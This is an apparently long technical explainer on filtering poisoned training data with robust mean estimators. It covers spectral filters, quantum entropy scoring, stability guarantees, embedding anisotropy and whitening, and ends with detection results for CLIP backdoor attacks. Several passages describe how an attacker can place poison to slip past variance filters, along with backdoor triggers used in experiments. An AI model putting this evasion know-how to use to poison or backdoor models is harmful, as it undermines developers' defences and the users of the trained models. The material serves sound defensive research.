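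One test used artificial data with 128 dimensions and between 1,000 and 10,000 points. The clean points were Gaussian, and the outliers, 20% of the total, lay in clusters on both sides of the mean along several perpendicular directions. Methods based on overall distance or on nearest neighbours did poorly. Scoring by the top eigenvector did better, but quantum entropy scoring increasingly outperformed it as the number of directions grew. The best value of α also fell, which makes sense because the weight had to be shared among more directions. Over a wide range of α, quantum entropy scoring was also better than either overall distance or the top eigenvector at finding photographs with artificially added dead pixels.

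Anderson and Phillips compared many estimators on corrupted data with Gaussian clean points, and quantum entropy scoring consistently performed best once they had adjusted the threshold. α seems to matter less than the theory might suggest, since they saw little difference between values from 0.5 to 200 in simple experiments. Their version removes a fraction τ/2 of the points in each round, or 500 points in the example if the defender guessed the contamination correctly.

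### Convex programming and the cost of each method

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a method that assigns weights to the points instead of filtering them. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), and the weighted covariance matrix must have no direction of excessive variance. With ε = 1%, the limit on each weight means that at least 99,000 of the 100,000 points must keep some weight. Giving equal weight to all the clean points and none to the poison meets these conditions, so a solution exists, and the variance argument shows that any other solution also gives an accurate mean. The algorithm starts with a candidate set of weights and computes the top eigenvector. If the variance in that direction is too high, it rules out the candidate and a region of similar ones, then chooses a new candidate from what is left. This is a form of convex programming, the search for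 a point in a region without dents or holes. The method does not assume a bell curve, but Diakonikolas and Kane call it quite slow.

Dong and colleagues compared the running times of several methods, including a faster convex program by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the worst cases are:

| method | running time grows with | value in the example |
|---|---|---|
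| filter using the top eigenvector | nd² | 10¹¹ |
| filter using quantum entropy scores | nd | 10⁸ |
| faster convex program | nd/ε⁶ | 10²⁰ |

Reading the data once takes time proportional to nd, so no method that looks at all of it can be substantially faster than the quantum entropy filter. The convex program's running time also grows in proportion to nd when ε is fixed, but it includes a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion when ε = 1%.

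These figures are a poor guide to how long a defender would wait, because they omit constants and real data may be far from the worst case. Lai and colleagues ran their halving method on 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) presented estimators of the mean and the covariance meant for practical use. Dong and colleagues ran their outlier scoring on 1,024-dimensional data without special optimisation, and on 8,192-dimensional data using the approximate scores.

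## What is guaranteed when a small fraction is corrupted?

The spectral filter stops when no direction has unusually high variance. Some poisoned points may remain in the training set, but they can no longer move the mean far. The proof assumes that the clean points are stable, meaning that deleting a small share of them hardly changes their mean or their variance in any direction.

### A definition of stability

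Diakonikolas and Kane define stability for clean data with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. Take any direction v (a vector of length 1) and any subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the clean set S. The set S is (ε, δ)-stable, for some δ ≥ ε, if every such choice meets a mean condition and a variance condition:

- mean: the average of v · (x − μ) over S′ lies between −δ and δ;
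- variance: the average of (v · (x − μ))² over S′ lies between 1 − δ²/ε and 1 + δ²/ε.

Here ε is the share of points that may be removed, and δ limits how far the mean can move when they are. The conditions must hold for every large subset because, under strong contamination, an attacker can choose which clean points to delete, and the filter also deletes some.

For a Gaussian distribution, we can find δ from a single direction. With ε = 1%, the mean moves most, by 0.027, when the deleted points are the 1% at one end of the bell curve. The variance falls most, by 0.075, when they are the 1% farthest from the centre on either side. Both conditions hold with δ = 0.028, since δ²/ε is then 0.078. For other small values of ε, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε).

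These figures are for unlimited data. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the mean of the 99,000 clean points is off by 0.1 even with no points deleted, so δ has to be at least 0.1.

### The certificate lemma

Suppose a clean set is (ε, δ)-stable and an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of it. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the largest eigenvalue of the corrupted set's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, then

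distance between the corrupted set's mean and μ ≤ order of δ + √(ελ).

"Order of" leaves out a constant factor that does not depend on ε, n or d. The lemma is useful because the defender can compute the eigenvalue without knowing which points are poisoned. If the eigenvalue is low and the clean points were stable, the mean is guaranteed to be accurate.

The proof is short. Let D be the distance between the mean of the remaining clean points and the mean of the poisoned points, and let v be the direction from one to the other. The variance along v splits into three parts, as it did for the spectral filter, and their sum cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue:

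1 + λ ≥ (1 − ε) × (clean variance) + ε × (poisoned variance) + ε(1 − ε)D².

The variance condition implies that the clean variance is at least about 1 − δ²/ε. The poisoned variance cannot be negative, so we drop it. Solving for D then gives an upper bound of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The poisoned points are a fraction ε of the set, so they shift its mean away from the clean points' mean by εD, which is at most of order δ + √(ελ). The mean condition puts the remaining clean points' mean within δ of μ, and adding the two distances gives the lemma.

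We can put numbers into the same inequality. Suppose the attacker in the example has only added points, and the filter stops with a top eigenvalue of 1.21. In a Gaussian sample of this size, the clean variance is at least about 0.81 in every direction. Therefore

1.21 ≥ 0.99 × 0.81 + 0.0099 × D²,

which gives D ≤ 6.4. The poison can shift the mean by at most 0.064, wherever the attacker puts it, compared with 0.32 when the defender filters by distance.

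The proof uses only the lower limit on the clean variance. The filter also needs the upper limit, which ensures that a very high variance comes from the poison before any points are deleted. The filter can keep deleting points until λ is of order δ²/ε, when √(ελ) and the whole error are of order δ. The accuracy therefore depends on how small δ is for the clean data.

### Error rates and their limits

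A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails in every direction thin out at least as fast as those of a bell curve. A weaker assumption is a bounded fourth moment, which limits the average fourth power of the distance from the mean in any direction. The weakest assumption here limits only the variance. The table compares the errors that Diakonikolas and Kane report when there is enough data with the lowest errors any method could achieve. Both leave out constant factors.

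| clean points | efficient methods | best possible | efficient methods at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | 0.021 |
| sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| bounded fourth moment, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| variance at most 1, otherwise unknown | √ε | √ε | 0.10 |

None of these errors grows with the dimension, but each has a lower limit that no method can beat. A one-dimensional example shows why. Two bell curves with variance 1 and means 0.025 apart differ in about 1% of their area. Whichever curve the clean points come from, the attacker can add points where the other curve is higher. With 1% contamination, both cases produce the same mixture, so any estimate is wrong by about 0.013 in at least one of them. The median moves by about 0.013 under 1% contamination, so it reaches this limit.

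More data doesn't help, because even a defender with infinitely many points, who would know the mixture exactly, could not tell which distribution was the clean one. The error can go to zero if we restrict what the attacker may add. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) studies the case where each outlier comes from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the clean points but its own mean. This model may suit some measurement errors, but an attacker has no reason to follow it.

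When the defender knows only that the variance is limited, the attacker can cause a larger error. Hopkins and colleagues give an example that works for any ε. With ε = 1%, suppose 99% of the training points lie at 0 and the other 1% at 10. If all of them are genuine, the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. If the attacker added the points at 10, the true mean is 0. The data are the same in both cases, so the defender cannot tell whether the points at 10 are a rare genuine group or poison, and any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

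For Gaussian data, efficient methods fall short of the theoretical limit. Hopkins and colleagues state that an efficient algorithm reaches error of order ε under strong contamination, but the survey by Diakonikolas and Kane is less optimistic. According to the survey, a more elaborate filter reaches order ε if the attacker can only add points. Under strong contamination, statistical query algorithms, a broad class that uses the data only through averages, need more than polynomial time to improve on ε√log(1/ε). At 1% contamination, the logarithm increases the error by a factor of about two, so the gap matters less than the choice of assumption about the clean data.

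### How many points the guarantees need

The errors in the table apply once there is enough data for the sampling error, √(d/n), to be no larger than the error from the poison. For the sub-Gaussian guarantee, Diakonikolas and Kane require n to be of order d/ε², which brings the sampling error down to ε. For the bounded-variance guarantee, about d/ε points are enough, because the sampling error only has to fall to √ε. With 1,000 dimensions, and constants and logarithms aside, the requirements are:

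| contamination ε | n for an error of order √ε | n for an error of order ε√log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 100 billion |

The example has 100,000 points and 1% contamination, which is enough only for the weaker guarantee. Even if the clean points are Gaussian, the sampling error is 0.1, about five times the 0.021 error in the stronger guarantee. The guarantee for data with a bounded fourth moment requires an intermediate number of points, d/ε^1.5, which is one million here.

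Less poison calls for more data because the promised error shrinks along with ε, so the sampling error must shrink too. If the attacker in the example poisoned only 100 points, √ε would fall to 0.03, but the sampling error would keep the total error near 0.1. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ₀ Minimization* (2020) avoids this growing need for data by fixing the error that the defender will tolerate, so the required sample size depends on that tolerance and not on ε.

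For data with bounded variance, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, put the two errors into one formula. Up to a logarithmic factor, the filter's total error is of order

√ε + √(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n),

where τ is the probability that the guarantee fails. In the example, the first two terms are 0.1 each. Even for a failure probability of one in a million, the third is only about 0.01, so high confidence costs little. Their proof does not need the whole clean sample to be stable. A sample with heavy tails (more extreme values than a bell curve would produce) can contain a few genuine points so far out that they spoil stability. The proof sets these aside as if they were outliers and shows that the rest are stable.

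A defender with a fixed training set may care less about the total error than about how far the attacker moved the estimate from what it would have been on the clean data. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, studied this distance for Gaussian data. If an estimator is about as accurate as the ordinary mean when there is no poison, an attacker who can replace a fraction ε of the points can move it by at least order

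ε + √(εd/n).

Each term is 0.01 in the example, so the attacker can cause a shift of about 0.02, a fifth of the sampling error. The second term applies even if the replacements are harmless. For example, swapping 1,000 random points for fresh clean ones would move the ordinary mean by about 0.014. Iverson and colleagues also describe an estimator that nearly matches this limit, but no one knows how to compute it efficiently.

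### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate lemma gives no guarantee about individual points. All 1,000 poisoned points could remain in the training set without invalidating the certificate, as long as they don't raise the variance much.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that all the clean points are kept. In the example, randomised removal was likely to remove fewer than 3,000 of them if the attacker only added points. Under strong contamination, Diakonikolas and Kane's limit rises to a fraction 6ε, or 6,000 points, including any that the attacker deleted. The proof therefore requires a clean set that remains stable after losing 6% of its points, although only 1% of the data is poisoned. If the defender decides randomly and separately whether to remove each point, the chance of a larger loss falls exponentially with the number of poisoned points.

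The theorems also concern only the mean of the embeddings, and a model learns much more than that from its training data. Poison at distance 3 hardly moves the mean, but the same 1,000 examples might be enough to teach the model a backdoor.

Finally, the defender cannot confirm from the corrupted data alone that the clean points were stable. In the example with 1% of the points at 10, the data could have come from a clean set with zero variance or one with a variance of 0.99. The defender needs some other basis for assuming stability, such as a smaller, trusted dataset.

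### Unknown covariance and heavy tails

A defender who knows the clean covariance can rescale the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction. If the defender knows only that the clean variance never exceeds 1, it may be close to zero in some direction, and the attacker can add a variance of almost 1 there without raising suspicion. By the variance argument, this allows a shift of √(ε × 1), or 0.1 in the example, even if the clean points are perfectly Gaussian.

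*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) reports that filtering and reweighting methods still have this √ε error when the covariance is unknown. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that an efficient method would need about d² points to do better when ε is a fixed constant. In 1,000 dimensions that is a million points, ten times as many as in the example.

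Fewer points are needed when ε is small compared with 1/√d, which is about 3% in 1,000 dimensions. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate an unknown Gaussian covariance to within 10% in every direction from roughly ε²d² + d points. Earlier efficient methods needed about εd². The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better. In the example, ε²d² is 100, which is small compared with d = 1,000, so 100,000 points should be plenty. With 10% contamination, ε²d² would be 10,000.

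Their algorithm relies on sum-of-squares proofs, which show that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. A computer can search for such proofs by convex programming, but the running time is a power of n, and the exponent rises as the defender uses less data. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle more than what a developer could run on 100,000 embeddings. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) describes an efficient algorithm that needs close to the minimum amount of data when contamination is above 1/d but well below 1/√d. The example's 1% is between 1/d and 1/√d, but not far below 1/√d.

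The sum-of-squares approach also works beyond Gaussian data. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) proves that every sub-Gaussian distribution has the kind of proof these algorithms need. For linear regression, according to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), nobody yet knows the best trade-off between amount of data, robustness and error that an efficient algorithm can reach, even when the inputs are Gaussian with unknown covariance.

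For heavy-tailed data, Oliveira and colleagues proved stability for any distribution with p bounded moments, where p is at least 2. The error from the poison is then of order ε^(1 − 1/p), which ranges from √ε at p = 2 to nearly ε when p is large. Their methods reweight the points using one top eigenvector per step and do not require p to be known. Improving on √ε again requires a covariance that is known or equal in all directions. The share of points that the defender is prepared to discard must also be slightly above ε and below one third. The one-third limit also appeared in their experiments.

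Their sampling error depends on the sum of the variances of the clean data, not directly on d. If the clean points in the example varied in only 50 directions, with variance 1 in each, the error would fall from 0.1 to about 0.02.

Heavy tails can also make small clean samples unstable. In *Outlier-Robust Sparse Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) consider points that each lie at distance √d along a randomly chosen coordinate axis. The distribution has variance 1 along every axis, but a sample of 500 points in 1,000 dimensions leaves at least half the axes empty and has variance of at least 2 along the others, and no large part of the sample is stable. They wanted to use fewer than d points, which is possible when the mean has only a few non-zero entries, so they clipped every coordinate to a limited range around a rough estimate of the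 mean before filtering.

### When the defender does not know ε

Most of these algorithms require the defender to set an upper limit β on the contamination, and they guarantee an error of at most f(β), which grows with β. If β is below the true contamination, the guarantee no longer applies and the error can be arbitrarily large. Setting β too high keeps the guarantee but makes it weaker than necessary. For example, if the error bound is √β, assuming 4% contamination when the truth is 1% doubles the bound from 0.1 to 0.2.

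Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, found a way around this that works with any such algorithm. The defender runs the algorithm with several values of β, for example 40%, 20%, 10% and so on, then chooses the smallest β whose estimate is compatible with the estimates for all larger values. Two estimates are compatible if the distance between them is at most the sum of their guaranteed error bounds.

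To see why this works, suppose the true contamination ε is one of the values tried. Every run with β ≥ ε gives an estimate within f(β) of the true mean, so these estimates are all compatible. The chosen β is therefore no larger than ε. Its estimate lies within 2f(ε) of the estimate for ε, which is itself within f(ε) of the true mean. The total error is at most 3f(ε), three times the bound the defender could have guaranteed if ε were known. If ε falls between two trial values, the next higher value replaces it in the bound, so a finer grid gives a tighter bound. Jain and colleagues also give a version with a factor of 2, which is harder to compute in general, and prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) uses their result to show that, in its setting, learning with a known corruption level is equivalent to learning with an unknown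 one.

In practice, a wrong guess about the contaminated fraction may do little harm. Anderson and Phillips varied the assumed fraction from 1% to 46% when the true figure was 20%, and most estimators performed almost identically. Quantum entropy scoring, for example, keeps running until the variance is acceptable, so a low guess only adds rounds. The exception was a gradient-descent method, which got worse when the assumed fraction was too low.

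This kind of stopping rule requires knowing how much variance the clean data should have. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia note that the filter also works without a known limit on the variance if the defender knows ε. Jain and colleagues show that the defender needs at least one of the two. Suppose 90% of the points lie at 0 and 10% at some distant value. All the points may be genuine, or the distant ones may be poison. Without a known limit on either the variance or the contamination, the defender cannot tell which is true, and the error from choosing wrongly grows without bound as the distant value moves farther away.

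## How does the shape of the embeddings decide whether a filter works?

The 1,000-dimensional example assumes that the clean points form one round cloud, with variance 1 in every direction, tails like those of a bell curve, and many more points than dimensions. Real embeddings can break all these assumptions. Their variance is often very unequal across directions (anisotropy). They form clusters by topic or language, some have heavy tails, and a small dataset may have no more points than dimensions. A filter that relies on these assumptions may then delete clean points, miss the poison, or both.

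### A few directions hold much of the variance

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 encoders (models that turn texts into embeddings), mostly on short English texts. The vector entry that varied most held less than 1% of the total variance in ten encoders and more than 1% in the other nine. In GPT-2, an early language model, one of the 768 entries held 41%. GPT-2's vectors also pointed in almost the same direction. Two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

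Nine of the ten encoders below 1% were fine-tuned to compare texts, and eight of the nine above it were plain language models. The exceptions were E5-Mistral, which is fine-tuned but still has concentrated variance, and multilingual BERT, a plain language model with well-spread vectors. A defender should therefore measure the shape of the embeddings instead of guessing it from the encoder's training.

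The shape can also depend on the instruction that accompanies the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with five encoders that accept instructions. They measured the shape with IsoScore, which is close to 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and close to 0 when a few directions dominate. Scores ranged from 0.005 to 0.21, and larger models tended to score lower. gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with search query instructions. The intrinsic dimension, estimated from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, was between 11 and 81, although some of the vectors had 4,096 entries.

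Other measurements also show that the variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next. *More Than Efficiency* (2026) found that the eigenvalues of Sentence-T5 embeddings decrease roughly as a power law on every dataset it tested. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 60 to 110 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in embeddings of language-model responses. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) found that eight directions accounted for 42.4% of the variance in RoBERTa embeddings, an average of about 5% each.

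We can see what such a direction does to a filter by changing the 1,000-dimensional example. Keep the total variance at 1,000, so that a typical clean point still lies 31.6 from the mean, but let one direction v hold 5% of it. The clean variance along v is then 50. If a share ε of the training set is poison at distance 31.6 along v, it adds about

ε × 31.6² = 1,000ε

to that variance. Doubling it takes an ε of about 5%, or slightly more because the poison also moves the mean. In the round cloud, where each direction holds 0.1% of the variance, 100 poisoned points were enough to double it. In general, poison at the typical distance has to make up about the same share of the data as the direction's share of the variance. This rule works only for small shares. For GPT-2's largest entry, with 41%, a single group of poison at that distance could never double the variance, however large the group.

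With 1% poison, the variance along v rises from 50 to 59, and the mean still moves by 0.32. To notice the increase, the defender would have to know the clean variance along v to within about 20%. A defender who happened to examine v could still find the poison, which lies 4.5 standard deviations out. But the attacker can place each poisoned point only two standard deviations along v and make up the rest of the distance in other random directions. The points then look ordinary along v and raise the variance only to 51.5, but they still shift the mean by 0.14.

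If the defender instead keeps the threshold at 1.21, the clean data alone exceeds it, because its variance along v is 50. To reduce that variance to 1.21 by cutting off both ends of the cloud, the filter would have to delete about 79% of the clean points.

### Too few points for the threshold

Even perfectly round data can exceed the threshold if there isn't enough of it. The formula for the top eigenvalue of clean data, (1 + √(d/n))², gave 1.21 in the example but gives 4 when n = d. Fine-tuning datasets with a few thousand examples come close to n = d when the encoder's vectors have thousands of entries.

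Anderson and Phillips tested this case on 500-dimensional Gaussian data containing 10% poison. They compared the ordinary spectral filter with quantum entropy scoring. The table gives each estimate's average distance from the true mean over five runs.

| estimate | n = 500 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| plain mean of all points | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| spectral filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
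| quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

With the original threshold, both filters did much worse than no filter. For an expected contamination τ of 10%, the original formula, 1 + 3τ ln(1/τ), gives a threshold of 1.69, but clean data with n = d has a top eigenvalue of about 4. The filter therefore keeps deleting points after all the poison is gone. Each deletion reduces n, which raises the sampling noise, so the filter stops only when very few points are left. An error of 20.81 is close to √500, or 22.4, the typical distance of a single clean point from the mean.

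The corrected threshold is

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)².

The expression in brackets is a standard deviation, and squaring it gives a variance. The 1 is the true standard deviation of the clean data, √(d/n) allows for sampling noise in the worst direction, and t/√n is a safety margin. Anderson and Phillips prove that the top eigenvalue of clean Gaussian data exceeds this threshold with probability at most 3e^(−t²/8) if t ≥ 5, n ≥ 16 and d ≤ 16n. They use t = 10, which makes a false alarm very unlikely. With that value, the threshold is 6.0 for n = d = 500. In the 1,000-dimensional example it is 1.28, compared with 1.14 from the original formula.

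With this change, the error fell almost to that of the clean points' own mean, which is about √(500/450), or 1.05, for 450 clean points in 500 dimensions and 1.67 for 180. A higher threshold also lets more poison through. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, 50 poisoned points could cluster about 7.5 from the clean mean without triggering the filter, which would shift the mean by 0.75. That shift is smaller than the sampling error, but far larger than undetected poison can cause in a large dataset.

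The corrected filters did about as well against several other arrangements of outliers, including mixtures of distant and nearby ones. Both ran in under a second for n = 500, while a gradient-descent method of similar accuracy took 82 seconds. None of the methods helped when the attacker removed clean points from one end of the cloud instead of adding poison.

The corrected threshold still assumes a clean variance of 1. When the variance was unknown, Anderson and Phillips divided all the vectors by one number so that the average variance across directions was 1. They tested this on Gaussian data with 500 variances ranging from 25 down to 0.1. Quantum entropy scoring stayed close to the clean mean, while the ordinary filter did slightly worse than before. But the largest variance was only about 0.4% of the total, so the variance was much less concentrated than in the embeddings of many real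 encoders.

### Clusters and heavy tails

Clusters of clean texts can produce the same kind of excess variance as poison. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* attributes 77.8% of the variance in its eight leading RoBERTa directions to a component labelled "category" and only 2.4% to one labelled "firm". Suppose 1% of the clean texts in the example are in Welsh and lie close together at distance 31.6 from the mean. They would raise the variance in their direction to 10.9, the same value the 1,000 poisoned points produced, and the spectral filter would delete all of them.

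Anderson and Phillips saw signs of this in a test with three equally large clean clusters, centred at (−1, …, −1), (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), and outliers around (2, …, 2). In 500 dimensions, the line through the centres accounts for about 40% of the clean variance, much like GPT-2's largest entry. The ordinary spectral filter got worse as contamination rose, and Anderson and Phillips suspect that it sometimes removed a whole clean cluster. Quantum entropy scoring was no longer the best method and had large errors at some settings. The dimension-halving method of Lai and colleagues did best up to about 20% contamination, perhaps because the three centres lie on one line.

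Heavy tails caused less trouble. Anderson and Phillips tried a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces many more extreme points than a Gaussian. The filters estimated the mean more accurately than averaging all the clean points did, since that average is sensitive to a few extreme values. With Laplace data, whose tails are only moderately heavier than a Gaussian's, the results were almost the same as for Gaussian data.

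### A test on word embeddings

Anderson and Phillips also tested the filters on embeddings from language models. They used ChatGPT to write 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means an area of study. They extracted the vector for "field" in each sentence from four encoders: MiniLM (384 dimensions), T5 (512), BERT (768) and ALBERT (768). The goal was to recover the mean of the clean "land" vectors after replacing between 0% and 45% of them with "study" vectors. The total stayed at 400, so three of the four encoders produced vectors with more dimensions than there were points.

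The ordinary spectral filter failed badly in all four encoders, even with the corrected threshold and the rescaling by average variance. It was also worse than the plain mean in a separate test on "land" vectors alone. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the clean mean in all four encoders. Swapping the roles of "land" and "study" gave almost the same results.

Quantum entropy scoring succeeded only with what Anderson and Phillips call early halting, a rule that stops the filter once it has removed more than twice the expected share of outliers, whatever the variance. Without this rule, in tests on MiniLM and BERT, the filter kept deleting points and did worse than the plain mean. The variance threshold evidently did not reliably stop the filter, so the result depended on this limit on deletions. The defender in this test knew the true contamination rate. If a defender expects 1% poison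 in 100,000 points but the true rate is 0.1%, early halting still allows about 2,000 deletions to catch 100 poisoned points.

Halting the ordinary filter early hardly helped. Anderson and Phillips also tried other rules for choosing how many points it removes, but these did not meaningfully reduce its error on the contaminated data. They concluded that scoring points along the top eigenvector is too sensitive to the shape of the clean data. Quantum entropy scoring is less affected when a single direction has high variance for harmless reasons.

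A simple distance filter did nearly as well in three of the four encoders. It estimates a rough centre and deletes the points farthest from it, removing the share expected to be contaminated. On MiniLM, it became less accurate as contamination rose. Its success elsewhere suggests that the "study" vectors were often easy to find, unlike the hidden points that defeated distance filters in the 1,000-dimensional example.

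In a similar test, Anderson and Phillips mixed dog pictures into a set of cat pictures and used the image network ResNet-50 to embed them in 2,048 dimensions. Quantum entropy scoring with early halting again came close to the clean mean. The ordinary filter still failed to improve clearly on the plain mean when they used many more pictures than dimensions, so a shortage of data cannot be the only reason it fails on real embeddings.

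These experiments measured how accurately each method estimates a mean, not how well it finds poison. Nobody designed the "study" sentences or the dog pictures to evade a filter, and Anderson and Phillips did not train a model on the filtered data. But the experiments show that a filter can work perfectly on Gaussian data and fail on ordinary embeddings.

### Whitening the embeddings

Whitening rescales the vectors so that the clean points have equal variance in every direction. If μ is the clean mean and Σ the clean covariance matrix, each point x becomes

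Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ).

Whitening divides each point's position along each eigenvector of the clean data's covariance matrix Σ by the clean standard deviation in that direction. The defender can then use a threshold designed for data with variance 1 in every direction without deleting most of the clean data.

Whitening makes poison much easier to find in directions where clean points hardly vary. Suppose the clean variance in some direction is 0.1, and 1% poison lies at distance 5 along it. The poison raises the variance there to only 0.35, which a filter looking for high variance would miss when other directions have variance 50. After whitening, the variance is 3.5, well above the corrected threshold of 1.28.

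Whitening doesn't expose the poison along v, where the clean variance was 50. The variance in that direction becomes 59.4/50, or 1.19, which is still below the threshold. The filter's guarantee now applies to the rescaled vectors, in which the poison shifts the mean by only 0.045, but the shift is still 0.32 in the original units.

The main difficulty is estimating Σ. If the defender uses the covariance matrix of the contaminated data, whitening makes the variance exactly 1 in every direction, including the one with the poison, so a spectral filter can no longer detect the poison. The defender needs either a trusted clean sample or a robust estimate of the covariance. The backdoor defence SPECTRE uses a robust estimate.

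One way to estimate the covariance robustly is to treat the products of pairs of vector entries as a new, longer vector and robustly estimate its mean. With 1,000 entries there are about 500,000 such products, so the shortage of data becomes much worse. Anderson and Phillips left robust covariance estimation out of their experiments for this reason. They also found that Lai and colleagues' robust estimate of the average variance alone was often too low. An estimate that is too low can be worse than one that is too high, because the filter keeps deleting data when even clean data fails the variance test.

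Full whitening is impossible when there are fewer points than dimensions. For example, 400 points in 768 dimensions have no variance in at least 369 directions, so the formula would divide by zero. A defender can keep and whiten only the leading directions, which needs less data, but the filter then can't detect poison in the discarded directions.

Another option that takes little compute is to remove the few directions with the most variance. Parupudi removed the top ten from each encoder and checked how well cosine similarity agreed with the similarity labels in seven datasets. For the anisotropic encoders, the average rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions had no comparable effect. For the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. A filter also could not detect poison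 in the removed directions.

It may be simpler to choose an encoder or instruction that gives rounder embeddings in the first place. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that switching from classification or clustering instructions to search or similarity instructions raised IsoScore about tenfold on average for four of the encoders. The scores were still far below 1, so switching instructions reduces the need for whitening but does not remove it.

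### Filtering each cluster separately

A defender can also group the embeddings into clusters and run a filter inside each one. Parupudi cites work by Cai and colleagues, who found that language-model embeddings form clusters that are each rounder than the whole set. The filter would then compare a Welsh text with other Welsh texts, so the differences between languages would no longer look like poison.

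The drawback is that each cluster has fewer points. If the 100,000 points in the example form 20 equal clusters, each has 5,000, and the corrected threshold rises from 1.28 to 2.52. If the attacker spreads the poison evenly, so that it makes up 1% of every cluster, a tight group in each cluster can lie up to about 12.4 from the cluster's centre undetected, compared with about 5.4 in the whole dataset. If all the poison falls into one cluster, it is easier to find, because it makes up 20% of that cluster and exceeds the threshold at a distance of 3.3.

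The poison may also form a cluster of its own. A filter that looks for outliers within that cluster would find nothing unusual, so the defender would have to decide whether the whole cluster is poison or just a rare kind of legitimate text. The defender can't tell from size alone, since 1,000 Welsh texts and 1,000 poisoned texts make equally large clusters. Deleting every small cluster would remove rare languages and topics along with the poison.

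Different clustering methods can find different clusters in the same data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* applied three methods to responses on 12 topics. One found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23. If a method merges a small genuine group with a larger one, a filter applied within the merged cluster may treat the small group as outliers.

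### Comparing each point with its neighbours

Local density scores avoid having to choose clusters. They compare how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested several, including the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF). For a point q, let k-dist(q) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The score is

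SLOF(q) = average of k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of q.

If a point q is 60 away from its sixteenth-nearest neighbour, while each of its neighbours is 30 away from its own sixteenth-nearest neighbour, q scores 2. A point scores about 1 if its surroundings are as dense as those of its neighbours. Because the score is a ratio, it can work for both tight and loose clusters.

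Comparing local densities would not find the poison in the original 1,000-dimensional example. A clean point is typically √2,000, or about 44.7, from any other point, whether clean or poisoned. A poisoned point compared only with clean points therefore scores about 1, as a normal point would. If its k nearest neighbours are also poisoned, the distances between them are tiny, so its region does not look sparse. The method can work only if the poison lies in an emptier region than the clean data.

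Huang and colleagues found that backdoor examples often do this in CLIP, a type of model that learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They downloaded the 2.3 million pairs still available from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the pairs, or about 230 to 2,300, and trained CLIP on the result. They then scored each image against random batches of 2,048 pairs, with k = 16. Even at the highest poisoning rate, a batch contains only about two poisoned pairs on average, so nearly all of a poisoned image's neighbours are clean.

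The table shows SLOF's results for six of the ten attacks tested, using two image encoders, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT). AUC is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The false positive rates are for a cut-off that catches 95% of the poisoned examples.

| attack | poisoned share | AUC, ResNet-50 | false positives, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT | false positives, ViT |
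|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small patch on the image | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 99.9% | 0.25% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| patch, with captions unchanged | 0.07% | 97.1% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| photo filter | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.27% | 97.7% | 12.8% |
| faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.03% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| several triggers and targets | 0.1% | 98.7% | 4.4% | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| one chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.5% | 5.7% |

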